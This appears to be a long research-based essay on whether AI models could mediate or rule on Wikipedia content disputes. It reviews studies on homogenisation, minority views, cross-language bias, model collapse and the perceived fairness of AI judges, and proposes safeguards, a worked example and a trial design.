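Most of the evidence on wording comes from opinion writing. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version for each person, who could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

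About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. Their ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of the writers' perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-assisted paragraphs were therefore more alike, but their writers' opinions also seemed 4.5 points more extreme.

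The distortions were roughly half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked from bullet points. That supports English Wikipedia's decision to let models copyedit an editor's own text but not write new text. But human review was a weak safeguard. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about the distortions didn't significantly change how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

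In 2023, Change.org gave petition writers in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI drafting tool eleven weeks before Australians received it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in the two groups, to separate the tool's effect from trends that affected everyone. Average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%, from a starting level of 0.240. The median petition also became about 54 words longer, but petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a comment.

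This is a useful warning for a wiki considering a built-in drafting tool, because everyone on Change.org used the same model with the same hidden instructions. But the similarity score compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it can't show whether the petitions lost views or only became more alike in wording. Petition writers also work alone, whereas Wikipedia editors rewrite each other's text and have to follow sources.

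Other studies suggest that wording usually narrows more than content does. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform but kept its core content. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays and found that AI assistance improved their quality and made them more alike in some respects, but more varied in how many perspectives they considered. With more specific instructions, the same model increased variety in the depth of argument instead of reducing it.

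Language models may already be changing Wikipedia's prose. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) had models revise articles and found that, on most measures, real articles had been shifting in the same direction as the revisions. The shift could have other causes, and it concerns style, not which views the articles include.

Some claims about uniformity are too strong. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. It reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the rest used many different images, including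 pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of them still passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. Two articles on the same battle would look similar by this kind of measure even if they disagreed about who won. The models' answers were more repetitive than this explains, but prompting the models differently increased the variety. If a model has learned about a minority view but tends not to mention it, an editor may be able to get it by asking.

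### Which claims and opinions survive

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety in what models claim, which is closer to an encyclopedia's concerns. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If p is the share of claims in a group, then:

effective number of claims = exp(−Σ p ln p)

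Three claims that appear equally often score 3. If one makes up 98% of the total and the other two 1% each, the score is 1.12, even though all three are present.

Language models' answers have mostly become more varied over the past few years. GPT-5, the most varied model tested, scored 2,621 for variety on average, below the 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search. Smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. Models also gave more varied answers when they could draw on search results, which for Wikipedia favours giving a model a broad set of sources over relying on what it learned in training. The scores count false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

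Summaries can also underrepresent minority views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had 18 models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. People who thought they held a minority opinion were less well represented, by up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For opinions that software identified as unusual, the average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, compared with at most 0.002 for opinions picked at random.

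A fair summary would give a rare opinion less space, so some gap is reasonable. The scores came from a small model whose ratings matched people's only moderately well. Model mediation also doesn't inevitably neglect minority opinions, since the Habermas Machine slightly overweighted them once people could object to its drafts.

A model with an opinion can narrow the discussion earlier, while people are still writing. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an AI assistant that was either positive or critical about the subject covered a narrower set of topics than people who wrote alone, and the two assistants influenced them in different directions. An editor who asks a model to outline the arguments before reading the sources could easily have the same problem.

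### What disagreement contributes

Settling a dispute quickly can deprive an article of improvements that further argument would have produced. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) compared the politics of Wikipedia's editors with the quality of more than 200,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles on American conservatism and liberalism. They measured an article's polarisation as the variance of its editors' scores, which is high when both ends of the scale are well represented.

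More polarised groups produced better articles, according to software that grades quality from the text. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.8 for science. One unit is a large change, from a group with identical politics to one split evenly between the two extremes. A rise of 0.1 would multiply the odds for a political article by about 1.34 (18.88^0.1), which is still a useful improvement.

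Discussions on the talk pages may explain why. The most polarised third of groups discussed a 5.6% narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third, in 23.4% more varied language. Shi and colleagues also found that polarised groups argued at greater length, were less abusive and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. One editor recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality but thought the article was better for it. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, James Evans, one of the researchers, credits Wikipedia's rules and warns that without such rules a community can become toxic, with shorter conversations and worse results.

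This evidence is correlational because editors chose which articles to work on, and people who enjoy arguing with opponents may be better editors. The measure of politics was also rough. It correlated with party identification at only 0.35 in a survey that included 28 usable American answers. But *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political disagreement among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength.

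If arguing improves articles, a model that proposes a compromise after the third comment could make an article worse even if everyone accepts the compromise, because the editors might never look for the sources they would have needed to win. A mediator could reduce this risk by first asking each side for its best source and waiting for the other side to respond. Nobody seems to have tested whether articles are better when a model intervenes late, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

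### Views that editors missed

A small group of like-minded editors can narrow an article without AI, and a model can sometimes widen it again. In *WikiGap*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language technology to find facts in the French, Russian and Chinese Wikipedias that were missing from the English one. They note, for example, that only the Russian edition mentioned Apple chief executive Tim Cook's association with the war in Ukraine. Their tool highlights related passages in the English article and shows the missing facts in a sidebar.

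In a 21-person test, participants answered questions about food more quickly and accurately with WikiGap than with Wikipedia's usual links to other languages. Many had assumed that English Wikipedia already contained everything in the other editions. The tool shows differences between editions but doesn't merge them into one text, so editors can still decide whether a fact belongs in the English article.

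Models can add arguments to a live discussion too. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments, the second with 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing AI in healthcare. A bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. English Wikipedia's rules wouldn't let an editor post such a bot's comments on a talk page, but the editor could privately ask a model what the discussion had missed and then look for reliable sources.

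More views don't always make a better article, because due weight requires editors to leave some out. Suppose 95 of 100 reliable sources attribute a disease to a virus, 5 to a genetic defect, and none to mobile phone masts, but the article gives all three explanations equal space. By Wright and colleagues' formula, the article scores 3. If a model removes the mast explanation and weights the other two in proportion to the sources, the score falls to 1.22 and the article is much better. If the model also removes the genetic explanation, the score falls only a little further, to 1, but the article then omits a view that deserved a sentence.

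To find out whether mediation narrows the range of views in Wikipedia articles, researchers should compare each view's share of the article with its share of the reliable sources, before and after the model intervenes. Counting views or measuring similarity instead would penalise a model for removing nonsense.

### Differences between language editions

Wikipedia editions in different languages can also cite almost entirely different sources. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compared Romanian and Hungarian accounts of the Battle of Posada and found that they shared only 2 of 119 sources. If one model wrote a single account for both editions, it could discard much of what one country's historians had written. But if the editions are left alone, editors of each can keep ignoring good sources cited in the other.

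When Wright and colleagues asked models in English about particular countries, the answers reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition for five of the eight countries they compared, and significantly less for none. A model that settled disputes from memory could therefore spread the English account to other editions.

When documents in different languages conflict, a model is more likely to favor the one in the language of the question. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a Wikipedia article in English and its counterpart in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, then asked the same question in both languages. When only the non-English article contained the answer, the larger commercial models generally found it whichever language the question was in.

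The researchers then changed a fact in the English article so that the two disagreed. On average, models gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English. The pattern held when the researchers swapped the two versions of the fact. GPT-5.5, for example, gave the English article's answer 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language.

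Editions would still differ, but for the bad reason that a model may favour whichever side is asking. A Romanian editor and a Hungarian editor could ask the same model about Posada and each be told that their own side was right. *Same question, different history* (2026) found similar behaviour on questions about who invented a technology, and warns that on more sensitive history a model could give each public the version that flatters it most. The behaviour varied widely between models, so developers can probably reduce it.

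Ki and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap in three small models by training them further, in one case cutting it from 63.0 points to 1.5. But they trained the models to prefer the original answer over one they had planted, and in a real dispute nobody can say in advance which answer a model should prefer. The researchers think a model should report a conflict it can't resolve, as the neutrality policy asks editors to do. A simple test of a mediator would be to ask it the same question in both languages and check that it reports both accounts each time.

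### When models learn from text that models settled

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so a model's ruling on an article could influence later models. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the danger with a die. A fair die rolled ten times has about a 16% chance of showing no twos ((5/6)¹⁰). If that happens and you reweight the die to match those rolls, it can never roll a two again. A view that appears in few articles can disappear in the same way when a model learns from a limited sample of another model's writing.

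Researchers call this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) points out that rare patterns fade first, while average performance still looks stable. Standard tests could therefore miss the loss of a minority view. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), if each generation of a model trains only on the previous one's output, only one outcome eventually survives, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original share. Under those conditions, a view with a 5% share would have a 95% chance of vanishing.

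Real training is less extreme because developers mix in human writing, which according to the review can keep the process stable if the share of generated text stays low enough. *Position* (2025) argues that people use "model collapse" to mean several different things and that the worst predictions depend on unrealistic conditions. Developers can also clean their data, filter outputs or watermark generated text. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, found theoretical support for these remedies, but also cases where they fail.

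The loop can be much faster when a model searches the web, because no retraining is needed. Suppose 12 independent sources support one side of a dispute and 8 support the other. A model rules for the first side, and ten websites repeat the resulting article. The next model finds 22 sources for the first side and 8 for the second, so the second side's apparent share has fallen from 40% to 27% without any new evidence. This could happen outside Wikipedia too, since AI systems already cite Grokipedia and a few bots write most of the notes that X displays.

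Human editors can break the loop if they notice that the ten websites copied the article and count them as one source. Wikipedia could help by recording in the article's history which decisions relied on a model, along with the losing side's sources and arguments. Developers could then leave the resulting text out of their training data, and an editor who reopened the dispute would have more than the winning version to start from.

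## What a good AI mediator would do

English Wikipedia has already tried non-binding mediation with human mediators. Its Mediation Committee took content disputes that every other procedure had failed to resolve. According to The Signpost, by October 2018 it had heard five cases in three years, and its chair was doing almost all the work. Both sides had to agree to take part, and either could ignore the result. When an editor proposed closing the committee, about 33 people supported the idea and 11 opposed it in the early voting. The chair replied that the committee still handled long, complex cases better than the alternatives. An AI mediator would have time for more cases, but editors could ignore it just as easily, which is one reason to consider giving a model the power to make binding decisions.

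### The case for binding rulings

English Wikipedia has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, according to Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers*. Administrators don't rule on content, but they deal with much of the trouble that content disputes cause. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) studied 284 language editions and found that administrator numbers had fallen since 2018 in almost two-thirds of the most active ones, although more than half of all editions had gained administrators or held steady. It attributes the declines to weak recruitment rather than unusual departures: many qualified editors know little about the role, and the selection process is stressful. Wikipedia could fix some of these recruitment problems without an AI judge.

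Disputes are harder to settle on small wikis, where an uninvolved editor may not exist. More than 100 Wikipedias have 20 or fewer active editors, according to a research request on Wikimedia Phabricator. A determined group can also take over a larger wiki. *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, from the Community Data Science Collective, describes how far-right nationalists ran the Croatian Wikipedia for nearly a decade, blocked people who disagreed with them and used fake accounts to simulate public support. An outside ruling might have helped the nationalists' opponents.

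A binding ruling could also make disputes fairer by removing the advantage of stamina. *Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) quotes the Wikipedia researcher Dariusz Jemielniak, who wrote that when rules and sources favour neither side, winning is "simply about staying in the discussion long enough". The longer the thread gets, the fewer outsiders are willing to read it, and the editor who gives up often leaves Wikipedia. A model could read the whole thread and issue a ruling the same day somebody asked for one.

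Most of the time savings might be possible without letting a model issue binding rulings, though. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private alternatives to court, has a tool called the AI Arbitrator that drafts decisions in construction disputes for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) reports that, by the association's own early estimates for its product, cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, even though a person still makes every decision.

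### What better accuracy would and would not fix

Models misread sources, favour longer arguments and sometimes rule differently on the same dispute in another language. These faults should become less common as models improve, so anyone who opposes binding rulings only because of them should expect to change their mind eventually.

But editors still can't hold a more accurate model accountable for its decisions. When a human closer makes a bad decision on Wikipedia, other editors can demand an explanation, ask for a review and stop trusting that person with difficult cases. A model has no reputation to protect among editors, and the company that built it is unlikely to join a talk page discussion.

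A Canadian case shows why it helps to have a person responsible for the decision. The Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award* (2026) annulled an award in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and the province's health agency. The arbitrator had used an AI tool that invented every legal citation in the award. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning. A better model would have avoided the invented citations but not the court's other objection, which was to the delegation itself. The court held that AI may assist an arbitrator's decision but must not drive it.

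An operator can also replace the model that judges disputes, however accurate it is. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, describes a test in which three members of the dispute resolution company Kleros gave models 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reached the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases, but ten of the 11 changes favoured the company, so customers' wins fell from 14 to 5. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time (24/2048).

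The newer version wasn't obviously worse. In one case, a customer challenged a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant for years, and the company had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also judged the company's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. Wikipedia faces a similar choice when the evidence on a disputed sentence is unclear, and its editors have written default rules for whether the sentence stays. If a model were the arbiter, an update to it could change those rules in practice without a vote.

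Kleros has a financial interest in this argument because it sells decisions by panels of human jurors. It suggests a large panel of different models as a remedy, but this would help less than Kleros expects if the models make the same errors.

Greater accuracy could make one problem worse, because a community that rarely settles its own disputes may forget how. Suppose a wiki has 100 disputes a year and 20 editors who close five each. If a model rules on the 80 easiest, each editor closes one a year, always a hard one, and beginners have nothing easy to practise on. If the model then fails or the company withdraws it, few people are ready to take over. This loss is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it on Wikipedia. Gorer raises a related concern that arbitrators could end up reviewing AI drafts, and that reviewers tend to accept a machine's conclusions even when those conclusions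 are wrong.

### When people accept automated decisions as fair

A ruling is more likely to end a dispute if the losing side thinks the process was fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could understand its decision. People's beliefs about the judges' accuracy and thoroughness explained much of the gap, so it may narrow as models improve.

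Specific reasons help too. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, including one on an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister. The decisions came with either no explanation, a statement that they followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or an explanation that applied those criteria to the individual case. The individual explanations gave either the cause of the decision or what would have changed it. They made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but helped automated decisions more, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two.

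In a Wikipedia dispute, "this wording follows the neutrality policy" is about as useful as the statement about regulations. An editor could do more with "this figure leaves out people who died in hospital", because they can check it. A specific explanation can still be wrong, and people may find it just as reassuring when it is.

Human involvement also reassures people, perhaps too much. In the experiment reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 participants rated the procedure less fair when an AI had made a legal decision, but rated joint decisions by a person and an AI much like human ones. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,651 participants and decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Giving a person the final say eliminated the gap in perceived fairness overall, even when that person barely examined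 the AI's recommendation, although it only narrowed the gap among Black liberals.

The researchers warn of "human-washing," in which token human oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate. For example, if a wiki had a tired volunteer sign whatever the model produced, editors might accept the process even though its decisions were no better.

These experiments asked members of the public about decisions that didn't affect them. Wikipedia's editors would be judging rulings on their own work, and the 40–2 vote against AI-written articles suggests they would be harder to please. The findings are best used as a guide to what a mediator should offer, such as a hearing and specific reasons. They are also a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof of a good result.

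### A dispute from start to finish

*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes six stages that mediation usually follows. The mediator explains the process, hears both sides, identifies the issues, helps to generate options, refines them with the parties, and closes with or without an agreement. The researchers argue that designers of AI mediators have concentrated on these actions and neglected what a mediator needs to know about the content of the dispute, the community's culture and the people involved.

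In an invented case, two Wikipedia editors disagree about an event on 3 May 1921, when soldiers fired on striking dockworkers in the port of Carrow. Marek wants the article to call it the "Carrow riot" and give 14 deaths, while Odile wants "Carrow massacre" and 62. They have reverted each other four times and cite six sources between them. Both agree to try an AI mediator.

**Restating each side.** The mediator's first summary says Marek considers the government's 1921 inquiry the most reliable source. Marek rejects this summary because his point is that the inquiry made the only official count at the time, and that readers should know about it. He accepts the second version. Odile's summary must say plainly that she refuses to put the figure 14 in the opening sentence, because models tend to soften a "no" into a preference. If three attempts at a summary fail, the editor writes it instead.

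The American Arbitration Association's tool has a similar step, in which the parties review the AI's summaries of their claims before the human arbitrator decides (*The AAA® AI Arbitrator*).

In interviews, Cho and colleagues showed 14 Wikipedia editors AI summaries of real talk page discussions, including one about whether French is an official language of Vatican City. Eleven saw value in such summaries, but they noticed that the AI had left out policies, the quality of sources and how the discussion ended. One editor said that a summary mentioning a citation to French Wikipedia should also mention that it isn't a reliable source. The researchers recommend that summaries include sources and any evaluation of them, but leave out judgements about who argued better and comments on editors' behaviour.

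Some of the editors thought it mattered who had made an argument, while others worried that a familiar username would bias readers. The mediator can address both concerns by hiding usernames while it assesses the sources and restoring them in the public record.

The mediator separates the questions in the dispute. How many people died is a factual question. Whether to write "riot" or "massacre" is partly a question of wording, but it also depends on facts, since "riot" implies that the strikers were violent and "massacre" suggests that they were largely defenceless. Neither editor has cited anything on whether the strikers were armed, so the mediator adds that question to the list. It may matter more than anything the editors have argued about so far.

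**Checking the sources.** The mediator opens what it can and reports the following:

| Source | Deaths | Term | Mediator's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inquiry, 1921 | 14 | Riot | Counted only bodies in the city mortuary; the same government had sent the soldiers |
| Union pamphlet, 1922 | 200 | Massacre | Gives no names or method |
| University press history, 1988 | Not read | "Massacre" in the title | Print only; Odile cites page 212 for 62 deaths |
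| Journal article, 2009 | 58–66 | Shootings | Compared burial registers with hospital records |
| Newspaper feature, 2021 | About 60 | Massacre | Took its figure from the journal article |
| Retired officer's website | 14 | Riot | Self-published; repeats the inquiry |

The newspaper and the website add no independent evidence about the death toll. A mediator that aimed only for agreement might propose 38 deaths, halfway between the editors' figures of 14 and 62, but that number appears in none of the sources.

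**The mediator says which sources it could not read.** The 1988 book may be the best of the six sources, but the mediator has seen only its title in a library catalogue. It therefore treats the figure of 62 as Odile's account of what the book says, and asks whether anyone can supply the passage.

**Drafting.** The mediator offers three openings:

- A: "The Carrow massacre was the killing of about 60 striking dockworkers by soldiers on 3 May 1921." This uses the name that seems most common in reliable sources, but it relies on an unread book to show that.
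- B: "The Carrow shootings, also known as the Carrow massacre, took place on 3 May 1921, when soldiers killed about 60 striking dockworkers." This takes the main name from the most detailed study available and gives the other name some weight.
- C: "On 3 May 1921, soldiers shot striking dockworkers in Carrow. A 2009 study estimated that 58 to 66 people died." This meets the verifiability policy with sources the mediator has read, and postpones the choice of name.

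**Recording the minority view.** All three drafts continue: "A government inquiry, which called the event a riot, recorded 14 deaths but counted only bodies in the city mortuary." This keeps Marek's figure in the article, attributed to the inquiry. The drafts omit the pamphlet's figure of 200 because no reliable source discusses it. The mediator logs the omission and the reason, so that an editor who later finds a historian defending the figure can reopen the question.

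The mediator posts the drafts without ranking them, because tired volunteers would probably adopt whichever it ranked first. If Marek and Odile agree on one, they edit the article themselves. Otherwise, the mediator drafts a question for a request for comment, they both approve the wording, and a human closer reads the answers.

Suppose a third editor now finds the book and sees that page 212 gives 62 *killed and wounded*. The two best sources conflict, so the figure of "about 60" deaths in drafts A and B is no longer well supported, while draft C needs only another sentence. A model that had trusted Odile's citation and issued a binding ruling would have put a mistake into the article and made it harder to remove.

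English Wikipedia's rule against AI-generated talk page comments would currently hinder much of this. The community would have to approve an exception, perhaps with a separate, clearly labelled page for the mediator's work.

### What the mediator's operator would have to guarantee

Marek can't properly object to how the inquiry was treated unless he knows which model assessed it and what instructions it followed. Those instructions might, for example, rank journal articles above official reports. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that when a court relies on a model's output, the prompt becomes evidence that the parties should be able to examine. It compares the choice of model to an expert witness's choice of scientific instrument. Because one update changed the results a lot in Kleros's test, Wikipedia should publish the model's exact version as well as its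 name, and keep using that version until the dispute ends.

The public log should contain every draft, the summaries editors rejected, the date the mediator read each source, and the name of whoever made the final decision. Nobody should be able to overwrite past entries, as happened with Grokipedia's log.

Either editor should be able to refuse the mediator. The AAA also requires both sides to opt in. The Mediation Committee's history suggests that people will often say no, and a stubborn editor might refuse just to keep the dispute going. If one editor refuses, the other should be able to go straight to a request for comment, without the closer being told who refused. The editor who refused could still lose the argument there.

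Any editor should be able to ask a person to correct the mediator's record, even if the mediator has no power to rule, because a misleading summary can shape the rest of the dispute. To keep this review from becoming a formality, that person should read the disputed source and write down a conclusion before seeing the model's. In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter of the project acknowledges the fear that human arbitrators will rubber-stamp the AI's drafts, but prefers to believe that they will be extra vigilant. Wikipedia could test its reviewers' vigilance by occasionally planting a known error and counting how many reviewers find it.

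The mediator should also abstain when it can't read a decisive source, when its assessment fails the swap test, or when the dispute depends on a choice that policy leaves to editors. The operator should publish how often the mediator abstains, because an almost useless mediator could have a very low error rate if it abstained from every difficult case.

Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Kleros points out that a company has an incentive to choose whichever model tends to rule in its favour, and using Grok to mediate disputes over the Elon Musk article would be an obvious conflict of interest. Editors should choose the model and write its instructions, and should never use one from a company with a stake in the article. Ideally they would run an open model themselves, though it may perform worse. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tested models on heated online arguments and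 found that GPT and Claude consistently beat open-source models at judging and steering the conflict. It describes the models' abilities overall as "promising yet uneven". Open models have improved since then, so editors should repeat the comparison before deciding to depend on one company.

The mediator should also have some independence from the wiki it serves. The group that controlled the Croatian Wikipedia would have wanted to write an AI mediator's instructions. On small wikis, volunteers from other language editions should keep a copy of the log and approve changes to the instructions.

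### How to test it

Researchers could begin with past disputes, but they should use requests for comment that closed after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the outcome might be in that data. Im and colleagues' dataset shows how to assemble such a collection but is too old to use here. The model should work from saved copies of the sources and the discussion as they stood before the closure, since a web search could turn up the finished article.

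For each dispute, an experienced volunteer would prepare the same kind of summary and source notes as the model. Editors not involved in the dispute would assess both versions without knowing which was which. The two versions should use the same template and be similar in length, because headings and long explanations could reveal which one the model wrote. The assessors should also guess who wrote each version, and if they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

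Old disputes can't show whether the parties would have accepted the mediator or how much time it would have saved. That requires a live trial, in which researchers randomly assign new disputes to one of three groups:

1. Wikipedia's usual procedures.
2. The AI mediator.
3. A plain form that takes the editors through the same steps without AI.

All the editors should agree in advance to accept any of the three, because otherwise the more cooperative editors might end up with the mediator. The form is included because restating an opponent's view and separating facts from wording may produce most of the benefit. If the form works as well as the mediator, Wikipedia can get the same benefit without using a model.

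The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 60% of disputes reach a settled result under the usual procedures and the mediator raises this to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353 disputes

Three groups would need about 1,060 disputes in total. Im and colleagues' collection averages roughly 1,000 requests a year, so the trial would take about three years if a third of the editors consented. Detecting a rise to 75% would need only about 150 disputes per group, which would take about 16 months. Models could change a great deal in either period, so researchers should use one model version throughout the main trial and rerun the test on old disputes whenever a new version appears.

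A higher settlement rate alone wouldn't prove much, because editors can settle on something false. The trial needs several measures, each with its own weakness:

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Party acceptance | Ask each side whether the summary was accurate and the process fair | Winners are happier, so compare losers with losers |
| Later reversal | Count outcomes that editors overturn within a year | Opponents may have given up |
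| Source errors | Have assessors open every cited source | Sources nobody can obtain may hide errors |
| Minority views kept | Compare each view's share of the article with its share of reliable sources | Assessors may disagree about which sources count |
| Editor time | Add up the minutes that parties, outsiders and checkers spend | A quick settlement may have missed good sources |

Some reversals show that the system works, such as when someone finds page 212 six months later and editors correct the Carrow article. Assessors should therefore separate reversals that followed new evidence from those that corrected a mistake the mediator could have avoided. Researchers should also decide before the trial what would make them stop it, such as a higher rate of source errors than in the group using the plain form.

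### Disputes that could tolerate a provisional ruling

A provisional ruling takes effect at once but lapses unless a person confirms it. The AAA began with construction disputes that the arbitrator could decide from documents alone. These tend to be small and straightforward, and no one has to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. Wikipedia has similar disputes. Two editors might disagree about an architect's year of birth when a good biography is free to read, or about whether a quotation matches its source.

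The number of people who might see a mistake matters as much as the type of question:

expected misleading views = error rate × daily readers × days until the ruling lapses

If the model is wrong 5% of the time and its rulings lapse after 30 days, each ruling on an article with 20 readers a day leads to an average of 30 misleading views (0.05 × 20 × 30). On an article with 20,000 readers a day, the average is 30,000, so a volunteer should probably review the ruling before it takes effect.

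A model shouldn't make even provisional rulings on accusations against living people, medical claims, current wars or how much space a view deserves. Mistakes on these subjects can do harm within hours or are hard to recognise. In the Carrow dispute, the model could provisionally correct an editor who had misquoted the inquiry's figure as 41, but it should leave the choice between "riot" and "massacre" to people.

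Silence counts as consensus for an ordinary edit, but it shouldn't for a provisional ruling, because on a wiki with 20 active editors it may only mean that nobody has looked. The earlier text should return when the ruling lapses. If no local editor is free to confirm the ruling, a volunteer from another language edition who can read the source could do so.
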